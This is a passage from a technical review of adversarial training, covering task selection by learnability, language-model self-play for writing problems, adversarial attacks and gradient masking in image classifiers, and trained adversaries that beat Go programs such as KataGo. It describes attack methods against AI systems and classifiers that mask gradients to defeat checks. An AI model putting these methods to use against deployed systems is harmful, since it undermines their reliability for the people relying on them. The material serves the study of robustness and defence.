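Beukman and colleagues suggest that earlier methods avoided this trap partly because they measured regret imperfectly. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) argue in *No Regrets* that imperfect measurement creates a different problem. They examined methods that generate tasks at random, estimate the learner's regret on each, and store the highest-scoring tasks for further training. One common estimate is the highest reward the learner has earned on a task minus the reward it currently predicts. Another is the average amount by which results exceeded predictions, ignoring shortfalls.

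Both estimates rely on the learner's own predictions. Rutherford and colleagues tested them on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal using distance readings from a laser scanner. They collected 2,500 tasks on which the robot's success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The first estimate rose slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favour tasks the robot could already do. The second was slightly better at finding useful tasks but so noisy that it also picked many the robot had mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the robot sees too little of its surroundings to predict its rewards accurately.

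They propose choosing tasks by what they call learnability. If the learner succeeds at a task with probability $p$, its learnability is

$$p(1-p)$$

The first factor is the learner's chance of getting a success to learn from, and the second is its room for improvement. The product is highest, at 0.25, when the learner succeeds half the time. If we treat the learner's scores in the PAIRED example as success rates, the three tasks have learnabilities of 0, 0.21 and 0.09. Task 2 again ranks highest, and calculating this doesn't require an antagonist.

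The next table describes the tasks each method stored, averaged over training. Prioritised Level Replay stores random tasks, and ACCEL also makes small changes to high-scoring ones. The ranges cover the two estimates of regret.

| Method | Average success rate | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised Level Replay | 84–85% | 0.01–0.02 |
| ACCEL | 94–97% | 0.01 |
| Choosing by learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

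If the learner solved every stored task 85% of the time, their learnability would average about 0.13. The actual average was 0.01 to 0.02, so the learner solved most tasks either nearly always or almost never. Much of its training was therefore on tasks from which it could learn little.

Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling For Learnability, measures success directly. In the robot experiments, it tested the current controller on 5,000 random tasks after every 50 updates, then trained it on the 100 with the highest learnability. To test the finished controllers, the researchers generated 10,000 solvable tasks and found the ones each controller did worst on. They ran those tasks again before scoring them, so that bad luck on the first run wouldn't lower a controller's score. With a single robot, all the methods did about equally well on average over the 10,000 tasks, but Sampling For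 Learnability did better on its worst tasks than the other methods did on theirs.

Rutherford and colleagues also tried a version that scored tasks by how often the robot failed them, which is close to true regret as long as every task is solvable. When it chose only from solvable tasks, it did about as well as Sampling For Learnability, which supports their view that the fault lay in the estimates of regret rather than in regret itself. It did poorly when it could also pick unsolvable tasks, because it gave them its highest score. Picking the worst of 10,000 random tasks is still a mild form of adversary, and a setter trained against the finished controller might find harder ones.

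Learnability only partly solves Beukman and colleagues' problem. With hidden levers, the learner succeeds one time in 64, so learnability is about 0.015, and visible levers become a better choice as soon as the learner makes some progress on them. But in the T-mazes, a guessing learner succeeds half the time, which gives the maximum learnability of 0.25. A setter that uses this measure would keep choosing tasks from which the learner can learn nothing more, because a 50% success rate can come from either improvement or guessing.

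Sampling For Learnability also needs tasks with a clear success or failure, and it uses extra computation trying tasks it then discards. If there are very many possible tasks, random generation may hardly ever produce a usable one. Language models can help by writing new tasks instead of drawing them at random.

### Language models that write their own problems

A language model can write a programming problem and then try to solve it, and an automatic checker can judge the answer. In principle, this gives the model unlimited practice. Many methods reward the model for writing problems of intermediate difficulty, as with the software-agent challenger described earlier. But the problem also has to be valid, and practice on it has to help the model solve problems from other sources.

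Yang (2026), in *ANCORA*, studied validity using a tool called Verus, which checks whether a program provably meets its specification. A single model alternated between proposing specifications and writing programs to satisfy them. A proposal earned a reward only if exactly one of several attempts solved it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of exactly one success in $K$ attempts is

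$$Kp(1-p)^{K-1}$$

which is highest at $p = 1/K$. With eight attempts, the proposer therefore does best with problems that the solver gets right 12.5% of the time, which are much harder than those that maximise learnability.

Rewards like this fail if valid answers are too rare. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. The base model succeeded only 0.4% of the time. If that rate applied to every problem, about 97% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. The few remaining groups push the model in erratic directions, and Yang argues that this can lead the proposer to write mostly invalid specifications under any of three reward formulas. He presents this as a plausible mechanism and does not claim to prove that collapse must happen.

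ANCORA uses three safeguards. First, before the main training, the model learns from its own verified solutions, which raises its success rate to 26.6%. At that rate, all eight attempts would fail in only about 8% of groups. Second, new problems join the pool only if they are novel and the model has solved them at least once. Third, the original human-selected problems always remain available as starting points for new ones. In exploratory runs, Yang also tried giving partial credit for answers that merely looked well formed, but this repeatedly worsened the final results.

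With these safeguards, first-attempt success on the Dafny2Verus benchmark rose from 26.6% to 81.5%, 15.8 points above an earlier self-play method. In this setting, the model could practise on the benchmark's own problems. After training on problems derived from Dafny2Verus, it solved 36.2% and 17.2% of the problems on two other benchmarks. Those benchmarks may be harder, so the drop doesn't measure overfitting directly. The study used one small model and single training runs.

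Yang also proves that the pool of problems keeps growing if every step has at least some fixed chance of adding a new one. But a growing pool doesn't guarantee a better solver. He cites work suggesting that this kind of training, at least on fixed sets of problems, often makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, without widening the range it can solve when given many attempts. First-attempt success could therefore keep rising for some time while that range stays the same.

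Rewarding an adversary whenever the learner fails can still work if the adversary cannot make the task impossible. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) start with questions that a model reliably answers. They cut off a correct chain of reasoning at some point and have the same model, acting as the adversary, rewrite about the next tenth to include a misleading step. The learner has to continue from there and still reach the right answer. It can still see the original question, which it is known to be able to solve.

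Even so, the learner almost never recovered at first, so both sides started out disengaged. To fix this, Li and colleagues showed the learner the correct and corrupted versions side by side, had it write a repair, and then trained it to produce that repair when given only the corrupted version. Repairs by a stronger model were often correct too, but they were less useful for training because they were so unlike what the learner would have written. Li and colleagues report that four models became better at recovering from corrupted reasoning, and often answered ordinary questions more accurately as well.

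### Anchoring the problems to outside material

A checker can verify that a problem is valid and the solve rate can show how hard it is, but neither shows whether the problem resembles those the learner will meet in practice. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when only these two signals guide the setter. One model alternated between adding a bug to a working program and repairing the program. The fixer earned a reward if its program passed all the tests. The bug writer earned a reward if the fixer succeeded in some but not all of its four attempts and the number of successes fell within a chosen range.

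Training went well by the usual measures of self-play. Choi and colleagues matched versions from different points in training and found that both sides improved. Later versions of the bug writer produced bugs that were harder for one frozen version of the fixer, and later fixers repaired more of the bugs from one frozen version of the bug writer.

The results were different on bugs from outside the training run. Choi and colleagues built a benchmark with four versions of each programming task, differing only in the bug. People had added a bug to a correct program in one version and edited a language model's faulty program in another. The other two contained mistakes that language models had made while trying to solve the task. The fixer's success on these bugs rose early in training and then fell, most of all on the two kinds that involved people. The model had drifted towards bugs that were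 difficult but unrealistic. This matches Simione and Nolfi's distinction between progress against opponents from the same run and progress against new ones.

To anchor the training, Choi and colleagues collected 900 reference bugs, with equal numbers from the four sources. They used them in two ways.

- The fixer sometimes trained on a reference bug in place of a generated one.
- The bug writer earned extra reward when its edit resembled the reference bugs more closely than its recent edits did. A separate model measured the resemblance.

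They report the gains from anchoring in both percentage points and relative terms, which together imply these approximate success rates on 127 held-out tasks.

| Source of the bugs | Without anchoring | With anchoring | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 11% | 22% | 11 points |
| People, including edits to a model's code | 48% | 51% | 3.4 points |
| Average | 29% | 36% | 7.0 points |

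Anchoring helped least on the human bugs, where the decline during training had been steepest. This may be partly because Choi and colleagues used a validation set to choose which version of each model to test, so the comparison could leave out some of the later decline. The human bugs were also written on request, with instructions to make them realistic, rather than collected from natural mistakes.

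The tasks in the test were new, but the reference bugs came from the same four sources as the test bugs. Some of the gain could therefore come from practising on the kinds of bug used in the test. Choi and colleagues partly controlled for this with a fixer that trained on the same reference bugs while its bug writer stayed frozen. Anchored self-play had a higher average success rate than this fixer, so adapting the bug writer does seem to help. The test doesn't show how well the anchored fixer would do on bugs from a fifth source.

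The kind of anchor also matters. Yang's original problems keep the proposer close to valid specifications, while Choi and colleagues' reference bugs keep the bug writer close to errors that occur outside training. Another self-play method, SPICE, bases its mathematics problems on a collection of documents, according to Yang. Any of these anchors can also limit what the setter explores. A bug writer that gets more reward for bugs like those in the reference set has less incentive to look for other kinds, including realistic bugs that the set lacks. Occasionally training the fixer on reference bugs avoids this drawback, because the fixer still practices on bugs from outside while the bug writer remains free to explore.

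## Image classifiers trained on adversarial examples

The maze setter and the bug writer are networks whose behavior changes only through training. The usual adversary for an image classifier is a search algorithm that starts over with each photograph, looking for a small change that makes the classifier mislabel it. This adversary has no old attacks to forget, but it uses the classifier's own gradients to guide its search, so a classifier can improve its training score by making those gradients misleading.

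### The loss and the search

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained classifiers to minimise the worst loss near each image, the quantity that Uesato and colleagues later called adversarial risk:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, and the condition under the max limits the change in each value of the image to at most $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel brightness scale. The search looks for damaging changes to each batch of images, and the classifier then takes a training step on the changed images.

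The cheapest search takes one step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a 2014 paper, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Mądry and colleagues used a multi-step search, projected gradient descent, which recomputes the gradient after each smaller step of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

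The operation $\Pi$ moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the edge of it.

On a linear classifier, one step of the attack finds the permitted change that lowers the score most. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" when $2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$ is positive, and a picture of a cat has the values (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), which score 0.8. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, the attack lowers the first and third values and raises the second, giving (0.35, 0.35, 0.25). The score falls by $0.15 \times (2+3+1) = 0.9$, to −0.1. With more inputs, much smaller changes can have a large total effect. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if the weights average 0.05 in size, changing each value by 8/255 can move the score by about 4.8.

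Neural networks are only roughly linear, so a one-step attack can overshoot the point where the loss is highest. Suppose that along some direction the loss is $4\delta(1-\delta)$, where $\delta = 1$ is the largest perturbation allowed. The loss rises as $\delta$ increases from 0, so a one-step attack takes a full step to $\delta = 1$, where the loss is 0 again and the classifier looks perfectly safe. An attack that takes steps of 0.25 stops at $\delta = 0.5$, where the loss is 1.

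Multi-step search can also miss weak points, but Mądry and colleagues found its results surprisingly consistent. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the searches ended at many different places with nearly equal losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that rare, isolated weak points could still exist.

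Their best CIFAR-10 classifier, trained against a seven-step attack, correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. As with trained exploiters, a better search could still find more damaging attacks. When trained against the multi-step attack, their smallest networks learned nothing useful and gave every image the same label, which resembles disengagement.

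Researchers can calculate worst-case accuracy exactly for very small networks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, did so for two classifiers of handwritten digits. One had 97.5% accuracy under the multi-step attack, and its exact worst-case accuracy was 96.8%. This calculation is too slow for networks that classify photographs.

### Gradient masking

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a classifier trained against the one-step attack can minimise its training loss in two ways. It can become robust to every permitted change, or it can distort its loss near each image so that the one-step attack changes the image in the wrong direction. The second solution is a worse problem than a local optimum, because even a perfect optimiser could reach it.

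They found signs of it in a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The table gives error rates.

| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Small random move, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| One step, computed on a different network | 43.8% | 36.3% |

Adversarial training seemed to have almost stopped small changes to an image from fooling the classifier. But attacks worked again when they began with a small random step, which moved the search out of the area around the image where the loss surface was distorted. Changes computed on a different network also caused more errors than changes computed on the classifier itself. This is surprising because an attacker with access to the classifier should do at least as well as one without it.

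The classifier's gradients had also become less useful for attacking other networks. Image changes computed on it gave another, undefended network an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for changes computed on the classifier's ordinarily trained counterpart. Training had weakened the attack without making the classifier much stronger. Pollack and Blair's student avoids correction in a similar way.

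To address this, Tramèr and colleagues added training images altered using other, frozen networks, whose gradients the learner could not distort. Under attacks computed on held-out networks, the classifier's worst error rate fell from 40.8% to about 34%, while its error rate on unaltered images rose by about two points. But attacks that used the new classifier's own gradients, with several steps or a random first step, still worked about as well as before, so the method protected mainly against attackers without access to the classifier's internals.

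Other defences masked their gradients by design, for example by passing each image through a filter with no usable gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one conference. They found that seven relied on masking, and broke six of those completely and one partly. To get past a filter, they ran the image through it as usual but computed the gradient as if the filter changed nothing. Against defences that randomised the image, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Four of the seven defences, tested without added adversarial training, fell to 0% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' multi-step training, also among the nine, kept 47% accuracy.

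Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step ones.
- Attackers who cannot see the classifier do better than those who can.
- Random guessing finds errors that the gradient search missed.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't increase the damage.
- Even with no limit on the change, some images survive.

Any of these five signs is good evidence that an attack is failing for the wrong reason, but their absence proves much less. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the signs as a conclusive test, although some defences that mask gradients don't show them.

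### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training remained attractive because it takes less computation. A seven-step search computes seven gradients per image before the classifier learns from it. Wong and colleagues found that one step could work almost as well if the search started from a random point within the permitted range. They tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with a 50-step attack, restarted ten times.

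| Search used in training | Unaltered images | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven smaller steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

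The one-step runs took about 12 minutes, and the seven-step run took 69. In the runs that ended at zero, the classifier was reasonably robust until its accuracy against the multi-step attack collapsed over a couple of epochs, or passes through the training images. Accuracy against the one-step attack stayed high, so the training scores didn't show the collapse. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting.

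One explanation is that the training examples lacked variety. The permitted range is 16/255 wide, so a step of 16/255 ends at its edge wherever it starts, and the classifier never trains on smaller changes. After a collapse, the damaging changes tended to lie between zero and the limit, as in the curved example, where $\delta = 0$ and $\delta = 1$ are harmless but $\delta = 0.5$ is not.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a different explanation, arguing that a random start helps because it makes the final change smaller on average, and a single step is a better guide over short distances. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that steps of 4/255 avoid the collapse. This favours distance over variety as the explanation, because short steps are no more varied than long ones.

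Under either explanation, a random start only partly solves the problem. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. At a limit of 16/255, twice the usual size, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* measured 22.2% accuracy for one-step training with a random start and 30.7% for multi-step training.

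Checking the classifier with a stronger attack during training is a more dependable protection. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy suddenly fell. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, another 2020 paper, instead continued training but switched to multi-step training for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The classifier recovered each time and ended up robust, even without random starts. One-step training with random starts but without these switches collapsed after about 15,000 batches.

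### Robust overfitting

Accuracy on attacked test images can decline during training even when the training attack is strong. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against a ten-step attack for 200 epochs. Accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 56.8%, soon after they first reduced the learning rate at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end. Meanwhile, the loss on attacked training images kept falling and accuracy on unaltered test images rose slightly, so neither measure showed the decline.

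Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting, and they found it with every dataset and type of training attack they tried. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack dropped from 37.3% to 14.5%, averaged over the last five epochs, although it varied a lot between those epochs.

Robust and catastrophic overfitting require different checks. Testing with a stronger attack that was held out of training reveals catastrophic overfitting, because the classifier fails that attack even on its training images. Testing on held-out images reveals robust overfitting, because the classifier still resists the training attack on its training images but has become worse at resisting it on new ones.

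The simplest remedy is to keep the best version from partway through training. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to choose that version, and came within 0.2 points of the best result they could have got by choosing with the test images. Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent gain from newer methods. TRADES, a method that balances errors on ordinary and attacked images, had reported 43.4% error under attack, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance, but Mądry and colleagues' older method reached 43.2% when stopped early.

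Penalties on large weights and standard ways of altering the training images did no better than early stopping. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier did better, cutting the best version's error under attack from 46.7% to 40.2%. Wider networks also performed better at their peak, although they still declined afterwards.

### What the benchmarks show

Most comparisons now use RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 of the leaderboard's models, published up to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model got 93.6% of unaltered images right and 75.3% under attack. Mądry and colleagues' 45.8% came from a weaker attack, so the improvement since 2017 is probably more than 30 points. An attacker limited to changes of 8/255 can still make the best model misclassify about one in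 five of the images it would otherwise get right.

More training data and larger networks have both contributed, though the leaderboard doesn't cleanly separate their effects. A copy of the RobustBench table on Nicholas Carlini's website, *Initial Query*, lists two 2023 models with robust accuracies of 71.1% and 70.7%. Both were trained on 50 million additional synthetic images, a thousand times as many as the original training set, but both were also large networks. The experiment with 500,000 extra images is better evidence for the effect of data, because Rice and colleagues kept the network the same.

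*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, published in 2026, gives results for ImageNet models with perturbations limited to 4/255. In one family of networks, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 43.1% with 26 million parameters to 47.0% with 46 million and 49.6% with 104 million. But a network with a different design reached 49.5% with only 23 million. Two models with the same design and 88 million parameters scored 38.8% and 53.1%, so training can matter more than a fourfold increase in size.

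Measured accuracy still depends on the choice of attack. For eleven of the models, Mądry and colleagues' gradient search, run for 100 steps, left accuracy between 2 and 6 points higher than AutoAttack did, so it is nearly as strong as the strongest standard test. AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses, so RobustBench has a separate column for the best known robust accuracy and marks results that may be unreliable.

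### Other kinds of change

Each RobustBench score measures robustness to one kind of change. One CIFAR-10 benchmark lets the attacker change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8/255, for a total length of up to about 1.74 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). A second limits this length to 0.5 but lets the attacker put the whole change into one value, which can then change by about 16 times as much as the first allows. Neither set of attacks contains the other, so a classifier that resists one may not resist the other. Shifting a picture sideways by a few pixels can exceed both limits without making it harder for a person to recognise.

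Robustness to one kind of change sometimes carries over to another. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, trained with a cap on the change to each pixel value, also resisted quite large changes measured by total length. However, its accuracy fell sharply once the change to each pixel value went slightly beyond the cap. Digits are also unusually easy to protect. Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding every pixel to black or white gives similar protection without adversarial training, but this doesn't work for photographs. Athalye and colleagues found no masking in Mądry and colleagues' method, but they cite evidence that training only on changes capped per pixel value gives limited protection against other kinds of change.

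### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarially trained classifiers usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary classifiers do. Papers rarely report how many more, because they leave out the ordinary classifier's accuracy. Bunzel compared the robust networks' results with published results for ordinary networks. The last column below uses only the models for which he found a result for an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

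| Benchmark | Mean accuracy, unaltered | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean difference from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit per value | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total length | 91.8% | 76.4% | −4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, limit per value | 66.6% | 32.1% | −14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, limit per value | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points (30 models) |

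These are only rough estimates of how much accuracy on unaltered images is lost by making a network robust. The ordinary networks came from other projects with their own training methods, and some robust models had extra data, which could hide part of the loss. The averages also include older, weaker models.

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training has to lower accuracy on ordinary images, but in some problems it must. Suppose the large shapes in an image give the right label 90% of the time, while a texture gives it 99% of the time but is faint enough for an attacker to replace. A classifier that relies on the texture scores 99% on ordinary images and 0% under attack, while one that relies on the shapes scores 90% on both. This is the same choice as the one between policies A and B, and more training can't remove it if the shapes contain no further information.

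A classifier could probably be both accurate and robust on photographs, at least within the usual limits on how much an attack may change them. People can still label the altered images, often without noticing the change, so the images must still contain the information needed for a correct answer. If so, the accuracy now lost in adversarial training would be due to limited data, network size or training methods. Mądry and colleagues' results fit this view. They argue that robust classification requires a more complicated boundary between classes, and their small networks lost accuracy on unaltered images when trained against a strong attack.

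The benchmark results are inconclusive. In the ImageNet family described above, larger models were more robust and also slightly more accurate on unaltered images, with accuracy rising from 74.5% to 75.8%. But ordinarily trained networks also improve with size, so this doesn't show that robust models are catching up. Bunzel found that the accuracy gap between robust models and the best ordinary ones had narrowed over the years but was still more than 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet. Only two robust models were more accurate than ordinary models of the same design, each by about 0.4 points, which could easily come from differences in training.

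Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one can reduce the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. MixedNUTS, which does this, came within 4.3 points of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model, closer than any other robust model on that benchmark. It still ranked third for robustness in the table on Carlini's website.

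## Go programs: superhuman play that simple strategies defeat

Researchers have trained adversaries that beat the best Go programs, which play far better than people do, using strategies that an amateur can defeat. The programs lost even though they had learned through self-play against an opponent of their own strength, and even though an attacker can only place a legal stone or pass each turn. Robust image classifiers usually give up some ordinary accuracy, but a Go program shouldn't have to give up playing strength to become robust, because perfect play would be both the strongest and the hardest to exploit.

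### Attacking a finished self-play learner

Adam Gleave and colleagues first tried the attack on simulated robots, in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). They used humanoids that another team had trained for contests such as a penalty shootout and a bout in a round arena. The humanoids had trained in pairs for at least 680 million time steps, each against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent. Such an archive is meant to prevent forgetting, yet new opponents still learned to exploit the humanoids. As Tseng and colleagues point out, these humanoids performed below human level, so more skill might have removed the weakness.

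In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested that possibility on KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. KataGo uses a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning to guide its search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With no search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players, and at 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human.

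Their method, called victim-play, trains an adversary against frozen versions of KataGo.

1. Start with a random network, and have it play an early version of KataGo.
2. Train the adversary only on its own moves, so that it learns to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
3. When the adversary wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo or allow KataGo more search, and continue.

A random network loses almost every game to a strong one, so the easier early opponents help avoid disengagement. The adversary also learns to predict details such as who will own each point at the end, even from games it loses. When a program searches in self-play, it can predict its opponent's replies by working out what it would play itself. The adversary's search instead runs KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, although the adversary cannot see the network's weights.

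The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and at that point the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules that KataGo had trained with. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass. The rule barely affected KataGo's strength, and they repeated the attack with it in place.

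The second adversary exploited a different weakness, winning 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move and 72% at 10 million, while using only 600 itself. Yet it loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues note that earlier researchers had argued such cycles become rarer as players get stronger. The adversary won without being better at Go, so KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents had not revealed this weakness.

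### Why a ring of stones fools the programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Much of the skill is judging which groups can survive.

According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the second adversary wins by building a small group and letting KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones, for example by capturing the small group in the middle, but it rates the ring as safe until it is too late. An amateur who understands the attack can stop it almost every time.

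The ring itself seems to cause the mistake. David Wu, KataGo's creator, wrote in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the program solves similar problems when there is no large ring. In many of the positions it misjudges, editing the board to break the ring removes the error, even if the inner group remains surrounded.

Wu later added, in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, that rings are rare in self-play. The program often practices other fights between large groups, but what it learns there doesn't carry over well enough to rings. In the terms of the Hoyle experiments, ring positions seem to be key nodes that self-play seldom reaches.

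Other Go programs share the weakness. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but it had never trained against either program. People who learned the technique could consistently beat several superhuman programs.

### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to protect a Go program. The first adds ring positions to self-play, the second alternates rounds of attack and defence, and the third changes the network's design. The table shows how often adversaries won against defenders using different amounts of search. All the adversaries used 600 visits per move.

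| Defender | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Adversary's compute, relative to defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original ring attack | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Non-ring attack | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
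| Nine rounds | Final adversary of the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh, from an early checkpoint | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh, from the original adversary | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The compute figures include the compute used to train any earlier network that an adversary or defender started from. Tseng and colleagues measure compute in GPU-days, each equal to one day on an Nvidia V100 chip.

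### Adding positions to self-play

Wu began the first defence in December 2022 by having KataGo play about 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written ring positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples. The updated networks defended well against the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

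Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network, which had been through a year of this training. One of their adversaries won 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. This adversary exploited superko, a rule against recreating an earlier board position. It sets up a shape in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but superko forbids the move, so an adversary group that had seemed dead survives.

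Wu found that changing the superko rule did not affect the network's predictions in these positions. The shape is usually harmless and the rule almost never matters, so his best guess is that the network learned to ignore the rule and failed to learn the exception. The blunder plays out in two or three moves, so extra search corrects it more easily than mistakes about rings.

Another adversary did use rings and won 65% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the ring adversary's win rate fell to 3%, and the superko adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

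Tseng and colleagues then trained one more ring adversary against the May 2024 network. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its training used 9% as much compute as the defender's, including all the training it inherited from earlier adversaries. The new training alone took 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the defender's total.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence trained both sides in turn, starting with the undefended KataGo and the original ring adversary. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once the defender's win rate levelled off, the researchers froze it and trained the adversary against it.

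Every defender quickly learned to win over 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained on. It could usually beat all the earlier adversaries too. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which still contained games from every previous round even though the defender no longer played the old adversaries.

The last defender remained vulnerable to adversaries it had not trained against. After the ninth round of defence, the researchers trained the adversary once more. It won 42% of games against the defender using 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against a defender using more than 512.

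They also trained two held-out adversaries that had no access to the intermediate defenders. One started from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, saved before it discovered rings, and still developed a ring attack. It used less than 5% of the defender's compute and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. It won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, learning faster than the original adversary had against the undefended KataGo. The nine rounds therefore protected against these two adversaries only when the defender searched deeply.

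The defender also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the undefended KataGo when both used 4,096 visits. A perfect player would be both strong and robust, but a network with limited training can still lose some of one while gaining the other. Part of the lost strength may instead be due to the researchers turning off several features of KataGo's usual self-play to simplify the experiment.

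### Changing the network

KataGo and other affected programs used convolutional networks, and the closed commercial ones probably did too. These networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu suggested that they learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, which then fails on larger groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so it might not have this problem.

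To test whether the weakness depends on convolutional networks, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. It reached about top human level at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. But an adversary retrained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The adversary's compute total in the table is large because it includes 2,223 GPU-days spent training the original adversary, about four times the transformer's entire training. The retraining took about 410 GPU-days. Without any retraining, the original adversary also won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, so the weakness does not depend on convolutional networks.

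Network design may still affect how severe the weakness is. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on the same million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other had transformer layers between its convolutional layers. Each network then played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the hybrid in 24%.

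Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the hybrid, so its resistance to a known attack may not extend to new ones. KataGo's updated networks had also done well against the original adversary but later lost to its successors.

KataGo released its own transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These improvements are in ordinary play, and someone would need to train an adversary against the new networks to find out whether they are also harder to exploit. The results from 2024 give little reason to expect that a transformer alone fixes the problem.

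### Defenders that looked robust because their adversaries were stuck

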